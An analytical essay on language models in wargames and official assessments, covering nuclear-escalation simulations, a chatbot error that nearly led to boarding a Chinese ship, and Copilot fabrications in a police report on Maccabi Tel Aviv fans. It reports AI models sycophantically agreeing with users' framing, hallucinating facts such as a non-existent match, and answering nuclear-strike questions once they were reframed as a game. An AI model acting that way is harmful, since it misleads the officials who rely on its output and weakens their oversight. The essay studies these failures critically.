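In older simulations, either people made the decisions or programmers wrote rules for making them. A language model can instead read the scenario, reason about it in words and choose a move. This makes simulated leaders much more flexible, but analysts can no longer inspect a list of assumptions about how leaders behave, because those assumptions come from the model's training.

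Two studies from 2024 started the current debate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al.) had language models play out simplified conflicts, and *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al.) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that several of Rivera's models tended to escalate, and that Lamparth's were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Payne criticises such studies for typically using one-off decisions or simplified payoffs, which leave no room for reputation and learning.

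Payne therefore built a longer game. Two models lead rival nuclear powers loosely inspired by those of the Cold War. On each turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts its rival's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. The 30 available actions range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides move at the same time, so neither sees the other's move before choosing its own. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns.

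The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The one exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Threats did little to calm rivals, who de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something.

These figures partly reflect the game's rules as well as the language models' behaviour. After each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins outright. A leader who makes a concession while the rival fights therefore automatically loses territory. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, Kennedy and Khrushchev both gave up missiles and both came out better off than if they had fought. If the 21 games were independent samples, the 95 per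 cent confidence interval for nuclear use would run from about 77 to 99 per cent. Running another thousand games would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't test how the models would behave under a rule that rewarded compromise.

The rules don't fully explain the results, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2's own behavior also varied. In games with no deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time it faced another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. An official who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it restrained. Payne can't be sure that the deadline made the difference, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios.

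The game also included random accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Actions reached all-out nuclear war three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 there from a lower choice. Some of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, and the same mistake could easily appear in a one-page summary for a minister.

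### How the set-up changes the result

League and Dawson expected similar escalation in their simulated border dispute but did not see it at first. When both AI players set their own goals, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

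They suggest that escalation may come more from a game's objectives than from the models' disposition. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they cite, blame the training text, which they describe as containing a lot about the logic of coercion and little about de-escalation. Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote both of the 2024 studies, also attributes some of the escalation to the models. The notes to *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, a podcast by Schneider and McSpadden (2026), describe models as tending to escalate once the stakes become open-ended.

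League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they admit they cannot tell which explanation is right. Unlike in Payne's game, their players started without assigned goals and could write any move instead of picking from a menu. Separating the effects of these two differences would take many runs of four versions of the game, with and without goals and with and without a menu. These games would cost little to run with AI players, and they would do more to settle the disagreement than another large tournament under one set of rules.

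The wording of a prompt can also change how much a model escalates. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion, and framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. The probability of seeing the first effect by chance was less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. This is overwhelming evidence that the prompt affects the models, but it isn't evidence that Denmark or the United States would behave the same way. The study's escalation rate also counts harsh rhetoric and military posturing equally, so an official would need to know which had increased.

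The format of a question can determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) describes a test in which nine models decide the last move of a crisis after nine scripted rounds of escalation. The researchers changed only the language of the prompt. When they asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, several models refused, particularly Claude Sonnet. All nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. A ministry that has seen a model refuse to discuss a nuclear strike therefore can't assume that it will refuse in a wargame. This game also favors a launch unusually strongly, because the other side has no nuclear weapons and the launch wins outright.

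People escalate in these games as well. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared several models with human participants over two rounds of a crisis. Both groups chose more severe actions in the second round, with the people somewhere in the middle. Gemini and Claude shifted sharply upwards, while ChatGPT changed comparatively little. In political decisions, most of the models chose diplomacy and coordination, much as the people did. The 2024 finding that models are more aggressive than experts should therefore not be taken as a general rule. It needs retesting for each new model and scenario, and the models change quickly. By May 2026, three months after Payne's paper, the Greenland researchers were using newer versions from the same three companies.

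### Exploration and prediction

Wargamers answer many of these objections well by saying that a game explores what could happen and does not predict what will. Even a badly calibrated game can be useful if it shows one plausible route to disaster. If the defenders of the island run out of missiles on the third day of a game, the minister has learned of a weakness worth checking, whether that outcome has a 5 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance.

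Games with human players have weaknesses too. League and Dawson point out that players bring biases from their backgrounds, their condition varies from day to day, and games push them to act when real leaders might wait. Most of the supposedly analytic wargames they reviewed lacked adequate statistics or control runs, partly because human games are expensive to repeat. AI players make it affordable to repeat a game with one assumption changed. Payne argues that such simulations could become a powerful tool if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning. League and Dawson add that AI will probably inform real decisions in a crisis, so a game without AI would omit part of the process it is meant to test.

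But if a game does not predict, then Payne's 95 per cent is not the probability of nuclear use in a real crisis, and a ministry can't cite its win rate in a simulated war as the expected return on a missile order. Exploration is also limited because players can find only what the designers have made possible, so nobody in the island simulation could have discovered the importance of radar.

Official programmes promise both exploration and prediction. In October 2025 Johns Hopkins APL (2025), the university's applied physics laboratory, announced GenWar Lab, which would help military decision-makers "explore" scenarios. Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) reported that the lab would open in 2026, with AI agents playing staff advisers or enemy leaders. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* describes the lab's software, which connects a language model to AFSIM,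 an established physics-based military simulation. A planner describes a battle in ordinary language, the language model converts this into detailed inputs, and AFSIM calculates the results.

This is a sensible division of labour, and the laboratory promises a traceable record of decisions, which would let an analyst check how the language model interpreted the planner's words. If the model turned "a small convoy" into four ships when the planner meant ten, the simulation would give the wrong answer even if its physics were right. Physics can be used to calculate whether a missile reaches a ship, but not whether the ship's captain turns back. The laboratory says that even novices can use the system, but a novice who sees a missile track calculated from physics and an invented enemy commander on the same screen may trust them equally.

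Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative Wargaming* goes further, promising "better decisions". NextGen Defense reports that the laboratory is adapting GenWar and a related system, SAGE, to run on classified networks with sensitive data about adversaries, so that they can model enemy behaviour more precisely. Secret data could improve a simulated commander, but the added detail would not necessarily make it accurate, and outsiders would find the results harder to check.

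The most direct claim to foresight concerns Thunderforge, a prototype meant to help commanders plan campaigns and test battle scenarios. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, hired Scale AI to build it. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would include Anduril software and a Microsoft language model, and would go first to the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) quotes the unit's description, which includes "AI-driven simulations, and interactive agent-based wargaming". According to Futurism's *AI Agent of Warfare*, the unit also said Thunderforge would ensure that American forces can "anticipate and respond to threats with speed and precision".

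The Pentagon can measure how fast Thunderforge works. To show that the system anticipates threats precisely, the Pentagon would have to record the system's predictions of an adversary's actions and compare them with what the adversary actually did, which simulated wars can't show.

AI may also help to explain the results. Harper reported that the human players in the Mindgame tournament would get a review tool that includes a language model. Such a tool could help a losing player spot a mistake. But if the AI adversary won because the rules undervalue surprise, as they did in the exercises that Davis and Blumenthal criticised, a tool that reviews only the moves will not show the player that the rules were at fault.

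## How a machine's output becomes an official assessment

A chatbot's answer has no official standing while it is only on an analyst's screen, but it gains standing as people pass it on. Each person may leave out a caveat from the original answer, and later readers find it harder to learn where a statement came from.

Enough is public about two recent cases to follow these steps. According to anonymous sources, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. In Britain, police gave a safety committee false statements about Israeli football fans, and investigators later traced some of the statements to an AI search. The evidence for the British case is much stronger, because inspectors and MPs had documents, recordings and interviews.

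### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026).

The analyst behind the report worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises the account given by CNN's sources. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined this with public information and classified intercepts, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard form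 of an intelligence report, and circulated it.

The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft already in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered the chatbot's mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

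The analyst's query produced a false statement, and the rewriting made it hard for readers to tell that it came from a chatbot. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format "apparently" made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The word "apparently" is needed because no officer who received the report has publicly explained why they believed it.

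A standard report might have headings for the sources, their reliability, other possible explanations and the analyst's confidence. When a person had to fill these in by hand, a finished report was some evidence that someone had thought about each of them. A language model can fill them in within seconds, whether or not anyone has thought about them. Officers who learned over a career to trust the format may keep trusting it after it has lost much of its value as evidence.

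Some parts of the story are better supported than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of its sources. Four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The interception plan therefore has reasonable support, though all four sources are anonymous. The claim that war was close is one person's guess about how China would have reacted.

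Officials have neither confirmed nor denied the account. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters for the Pacific did not respond to CNN. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes a Defense Department official telling The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". A few days later, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter, as reported in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers to a "potential" hallucination and cites a public report as its basis, but adds no evidence.

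If CNN's account is right, people made several errors after the chatbot's initial one. The analyst circulated its conclusion without adequately checking it against the manifest, and others sent up aircraft before anyone had examined the sources closely. CNN's sources also described a military in which different organisations use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. The Pentagon office responsible for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A full staff might not have prevented the mistake, but the vacancies made a common standard less likely.

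The last check worked, which supports human oversight, but it worked late and perhaps only because the stakes were so obvious. Officers about to board a Chinese ship have a strong reason to reread the intelligence. Nobody has the same reason to reread a weekly threat summary, so a false line in it may remain on file until another analyst cites it.

### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Serious disorder had broken out around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. West Midlands Police had to assess the risk and brief Birmingham's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and other bodies advise on the conditions for holding an event.

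The most detailed account is a letter to the home secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary. The letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. The MPs on the Home Affairs Committee ran their own inquiry over the same months. In their February 2026 report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, they accept that the match carried a real risk, which the police had identified from genuine intelligence. In early September the police had learned of calls among some local people to "arm themselves". The force still planned for away fans to attend, and changed its mind mainly because of what it came to believe about Amsterdam.

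On 1 October 2025 a West Midlands officer discussed the Amsterdam match with Dutch commanders in an unrecorded video call. The officer took notes by hand, wrote them up in an email and threw the notes away. On 7 October the silver commander, who plans the tactics for an event, briefed the advisory group in person. Cooke found that this briefing was not materially inaccurate, apart from a colleague's statement about how many Palestinian flags fans had burned.

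The group's chair wrote on 9 October to ask for a "slightly more clear rationale" for keeping the fans out. The gold commander, who sets the overall strategy, replied the next day with a letter containing several inaccurate statements. MPs found that some of the letter's information about Amsterdam came from an AI search.

On 16 October officers briefed the group again, without repeating the letter's errors aloud, and the group decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets. The decision drew heavy public criticism, including from the prime minister. The chair then asked the police for a written report for a further meeting on 24 October, intended as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander's report for that meeting described a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. The ban stood, and policing the match cost an estimated £2 million even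 without the away fans.

The invented match cannot have persuaded the group to impose the ban, because it first reached the group eight days later. But claims from an AI search had reached the chair six days before the ban.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report:

| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's latest match in Britain was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
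| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| Some 500 to 600 fans had apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans had targeted individuals, not residential communities |
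| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one reported assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
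| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The seven errors other than the West Ham match all made the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans look more dangerous. If these errors were independent and equally likely to favour or harm the fans, all seven would go against the fans only one time in 128. They were not fully independent, since several concern the same group of fans, and Cooke chose which errors to list. Even so, the pattern fits his conclusion that the force suffered from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. He found no evidence that antisemitism influenced the recommendation.

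### Human and machine errors

One police interviewee told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Craig Guildford, the chief constable at the time, had told the inspectors and MPs that the force had not used AI. He corrected this in a letter to MPs on 12 January 2026. The Home Affairs Committee concluded from confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. It did not publish a full list of those claims, so outsiders cannot tell, for each of the eight errors, whether it came from the software or the officers.

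The figure of 5,000 officers looks like a human mistake. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned that number in the October call, but were describing their understanding of a deployment in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team. The police's own record of the call gives about 2,000 officers for Amsterdam, and the gold commander used that figure on 10 October. Two weeks later, the silver commander's report gave 5,000. Guildford eventually described the 5,000 figure to MPs as a "professional assumption".

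People also decided how to handle the machine's output. Whoever used Copilot did so without authorisation, and the force did not at first tell Guildford that it had been used. Some of the material in the written report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing it. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. Without proper validation, a rumour from social media or a misread newspaper article could also have entered the report, even if the force had banned Copilot.

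The force would probably have recommended the ban in October 2025 even without Copilot. It already preferred to exclude the fans by 9 October, before the first document known to contain AI-derived claims, and it gave the group mostly accurate information in the two oral briefings. This is less certain because Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation, even though officers did not repeat them on 16 October. On this reading, Copilot supplied false details that made the police's existing view of the fans seem better founded.

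### Agreement with the question

A language model may be especially likely to supply such details because it tends to go along with the opinion or framing in a user's question, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree with its users.

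In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the update had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode confirms that ordinary training can produce sycophancy, though a version that lasted a few days is weak evidence about the models officials use now.

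Flattery at that level is easy to notice, but an intelligence service should worry more about a subtler effect. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) quotes a Princeton paper from February 2026, which found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as confirmatory evidence does, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the hidden rule is "even numbers". A helper who offers 8, 10, 12 as another example will make that person more confident. If the real rule is "any rising numbers", only an example such as 3, 5, 9 would expose the mistake.

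The same problem can arise with a ship's manifest. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a cargo contains nuclear equipment, and asks a model a neutral question. The model answers "yes" for 80 per cent of cargoes that do contain it and 10 per cent of those that don't. A "yes" then raises the probability from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent. Suppose the analyst instead asks a leading question, such as which items on the manifest point to a weapons programme, and this draws a "yes" for 95 per cent of nuclear cargoes and 80 per cent of innocent ones. A "yes" then raises the probability only to about 6 per cent, although the analyst sees an equally confident paragraph in both cases.

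Neither the ship case nor the police case proves sycophancy. The wording of the analyst's question is not public, and the MPs saw the Copilot evidence in confidence. Still, confirmation bias and sycophancy would reinforce each other. Officers who already expect trouble from fans are likely to ask what trouble they have caused. A model that accepts the premise will look for examples and may leave out attacks on the fans, which the Dutch authorities described as part of the same disorder.

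People defer to their superiors' opinions too, and a junior analyst who knows what the general wants to hear may slant a report. But colleagues usually know who wrote that report and whom the writer was trying to please. If an analyst pastes only the model's answer into an assessment, the next reader doesn't see the question that shaped it.

### Lost caveats

In the report of 24 October, the silver commander wrote that 500 to 600 fans were "apparently intentionally" targeting Muslim communities. On 21 November an assistant chief constable wrote to MPs that the fans had "deliberately targeted" those communities. The force had dropped "apparently" without gaining better evidence, and the Home Affairs Committee quotes the later version as an example of a claim that the Dutch police disputed.

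The Dutch commanders say they gave the figure of 5,000 officers for Paris and presented it as something they understood to be true. By the time the figure reached the advisory group, it referred to a different place and the uncertainty was gone. The officer on the call had thrown away the handwritten notes, so nobody could establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

A forecast can lose its caveats without anyone acting dishonestly. If a sentence containing "apparently" passes through four people, and each keeps the word 80 per cent of the time, the word reaches the decision-maker only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Once someone drops it, later readers are unlikely to restore it because they don't know it was there.

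Caveats can also disappear when someone combines several uncertain steps into one conclusion. To decide that a ship carries parts for a nuclear weapons programme, an analyst may have to infer what an item on the manifest is, that its purpose is nuclear, and that the buyer belongs to a weapons programme. Suppose each inference has a 70 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before it. A careful writer could call each one likely, but the chance that all three are right is only 34 per cent. A language model told to "put this into standard report format" could turn them into a single sentence that begins "The ship is carrying", while a human editor might stop to ask about the buyer.

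The silver commander's report mixed material from the Dutch police with official reports and other information collected over weeks. The Sunday Times put some of the report's details to the Dutch police, who did not recognise them. Cooke thought this unsurprising, since only some of the material had come from the Dutch call. But to judge a claim, a member of the advisory group would have needed to know whether it came from a Dutch commander, an official inquiry or Copilot.

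### Repetition that looks like corroboration

Some of the West Midlands claims appeared in the gold commander's letter and again in the silver commander's report. One officer told inspectors that the force had drawn its main media messages from that report. Senior officers then repeated some of the claims to MPs, in writing and in person. Someone who had read the letter, the report and a newspaper interview might have believed that three independent sources agreed, when all three contained the police's own claims.

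Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it can make a weak claim look almost certain. In the manifest example, one "yes" to a neutral question raised the chance of nuclear equipment from 5 per cent to about 30. A second, equally reliable and fully independent source would raise it to 77 per cent, and a third to 96. If those sources had copied the first, the probability would stay at about 30 per cent. An official who counted all three reports without asking where they came from would overestimate it by 66 percentage points. The KGB created a similar danger when it demanded signs of an attack in the RYAN programme.

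After the ship story broke, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked Chinese analysts for their views. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reported that one of them, Tian Feng, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. That works only if the sources are independent, and a chatbot can make this hard to tell. The American analyst's chatbot drew on both public information and secret intercepts, which may not be independent of each other. If an intercepted conversation were between two people discussing a rumour they had read online, the rumour and the intercept would count as one source. An analyst might notice this when reading both documents, but probably not when reading a smooth summary.

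News coverage of the ship spread in a similar way. Within three days a shipping news site, The Daily Beast, Agence France-Presse, Ynet, Global Times and Slashdot had all repeated the story, and all of them relied on CNN's four sources. Some details changed along the way. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP article carried by The Straits Times, attributes the misidentification of the cargo to the chatbot, but the newspaper's own one-line description of the article blamed the analyst. One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" became a headline that AI had almost made the military start one. An AI search tool asked about the episode today could find a dozen pages and present them as broad agreement.

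### Recipients with little to check against

By law, the police only advised on the Maccabi match. The council was responsible for the stadium's safety certificate, and the advisory group recommended conditions for it. The elected police and crime commissioner told MPs that excluding the fans was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". But the MPs concluded that, in practice, the police were the main driver of the decision. The police sent an unusually large number of officers to the meetings, some of them very senior, and Cooke judged that the force of their case left members "little or no option but to accept" it.

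The MPs criticised the group more harshly. In their view, it accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. The events in Amsterdam were on the public record, so a member could have checked the police's account against official Dutch reports. Some members may not have wanted to check it. One councillor in the group had appeared in a video promoting a petition to cancel the match, and the MPs could not rule out political influence on the decision.

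The chair did ask questions, but the answers introduced more errors. The request for a clearer rationale after the largely accurate briefing of 7 October produced the inaccurate letter, and the request for a written report after the meeting of 16 October produced a longer document with more errors. The chair had specified that the information should be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Each time, the group was asking people who had already made up their minds to justify themselves, and it had no other source of intelligence. An official who has already made up their mind can use a language model to find more supporting detail quickly, so asking for more detail will not test a claim unless someone else checks the answer.

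The commissioner had better access but did little more with it. He received several police briefings as well as documents about Amsterdam, and told MPs on 1 December that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. At the same hearing, he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate report that contradicted the police account.

Even the MPs, who could summon witnesses, struggled to find out where the West Ham match had come from. Guildford told them on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January he attributed it to a Google search. By then others in the force knew about Copilot. The MPs accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead them, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Unlike the advisory group, the officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship could go back to the intelligence behind the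 report and see that it did not support the chatbot's conclusion.

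## Experiments on whether people defer to machine advice

West Midlands Police passed on a chatbot's false statements, while the officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship caught a chatbot's mistake. Older military accidents have also involved both relying on automation and rejecting it. In 2003, failures of the Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame an error in an automated aid and an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

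These cases show that both kinds of mistake occur, but not which is more common, because nobody records all the times an official sensibly accepted or ignored a machine's advice. In an experiment, researchers can decide when the machine is wrong and count every response.

### How researchers measure deference

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees some advice and may then change the answer. Suppose an analyst looks at a satellite photograph and decides that a vehicle is a fuel truck, and software then labels it a missile launcher. The researcher knows which it is, so the analyst's next choice falls into one of four groups:

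| First answer | Advice | Analyst keeps the answer | Analyst changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Sound rejection | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Possible algorithm aversion | Sound correction |

Researchers learn little from advice that agrees with an analyst's first answer, because analysts who trust the software and analysts who ignore it will both keep that answer. Researchers also need a comparison, such as a second group that gets the same advice from a supposed human expert. The difference between the groups separates deference to machines from a general willingness to take advice.

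This method detects only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. Measuring errors of omission, in which people miss what the machine did not flag, requires a comparison group that works without the machine. Suppose unaided analysts find 80 of 100 hidden launchers, while analysts whose software flags none of the 100 find only 60. The analysts with the software have missed 20 more launchers because they relied on it. A government that fears a surprise attack should worry most about omissions, but the military experiments below mainly test commission.

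### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

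Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The main result is that the rate with AI advice varied with how much they already knew about AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, an official who has just finished a one-day course on AI could be more likely to defer to it than a colleague who has never used it.

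The evidence for that is suggestive at best. The differences are only a few percentage points, and the upper end of the curve is based on few people, since just 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Switching answers was also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time. A further analysis of participants who had done badly during practice is more informative. About half of the relevant changes were improvements among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowing about AI does not obviously help people identify aircraft, so the better-informed participants may have been more careful.

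People did not consistently prefer human or algorithmic advisers. A human analyst changed more minds than an algorithm when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the algorithm changed more when they described it as still in testing. Participants' skill also mattered. With AI advice, those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right.

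### Cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main test used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the comparison group 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3).

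The paper also gives lower figures for automation bias, 3.9 per cent for the cadets and 9.0 per cent for the public. These appear to be the same errors divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right. The choice of denominator affects the paper's other finding much more. That finding is that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, and so were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

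Kahn and colleagues say these figures cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals do not fit that description. If 236 cadets each play five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions include AI advice, about 524 rounds should include AI advice, whether or not it contradicts the cadet. Kahn and colleagues count 516. They therefore seem to have included many rounds in which a cadet was already right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer, and to have classed these as rejections of correct advice. Such rounds would be common, since cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. The 45 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that anyone distrusted the AI.

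The finding about wrong advice holds despite this problem, and it may understate the gap between the public and the cadets. Wrong advice cannot mislead a participant who has already given the same wrong answer. This would have happened more often among the public, who identified only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. If practice scores are a fair guide, the public gave up a right answer after wrong advice about a third of the time, and cadets did so about a tenth of the time.

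The reason the cadets did better is less clear. West Point teaches all of them about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets also volunteered for the study, came from a selective academy and took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more common. Among the people in the comparison, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against training as the explanation.

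Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Its article, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), describes the cadets as less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot", but participants in the experiment saw a one-line suggestion about an aircraft and did not use a chatbot.

Cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' distinction as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it would be sensible to rely more on a tested system. In the experiment, though, the description had no connection with the adviser's accuracy.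 The result therefore also shows that a claim about testing, which any supplier could make, can nearly double an adviser's influence on future officers.

### Deciding whether to fire

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to a lethal decision than identifying an aircraft in a survey, which has no consequences. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system that recommends targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Some participants received the information from human intelligence officers and others from the system.

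Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people than from a machine, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although legal and ethical scholars often assume that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends.

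The result is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers always defer to a machine, but it doesn't show that their reluctance was a mistake. If human intelligence officers tend to recommend too many strikes, someone who is warier of the machine may make better decisions. The result also doesn't show that the added detail improved decisions. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, explanations encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. But explanations that raise approval of good and bad strikes alike would also close the gap, and they are an improvement only if they help people tell the two apart.

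Reports from Gaza seem to contradict the experiment. Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants, identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and some operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. A reader who quoted this on Schneier's blog wondered whether participants in the experiment had been more careful because researchers were watching, which is possible. Kahn and colleagues instead think that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the important deference happened when commanders set that threshold, and an experiment on the officers who approve individual strikes would not detect it.

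In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a simpler aid, which labels objects on a screen. They asked 81 trainee officers to protect a patrol with a remotely operated gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. The labels were accurate in some clips, wrong in others and absent in the rest.

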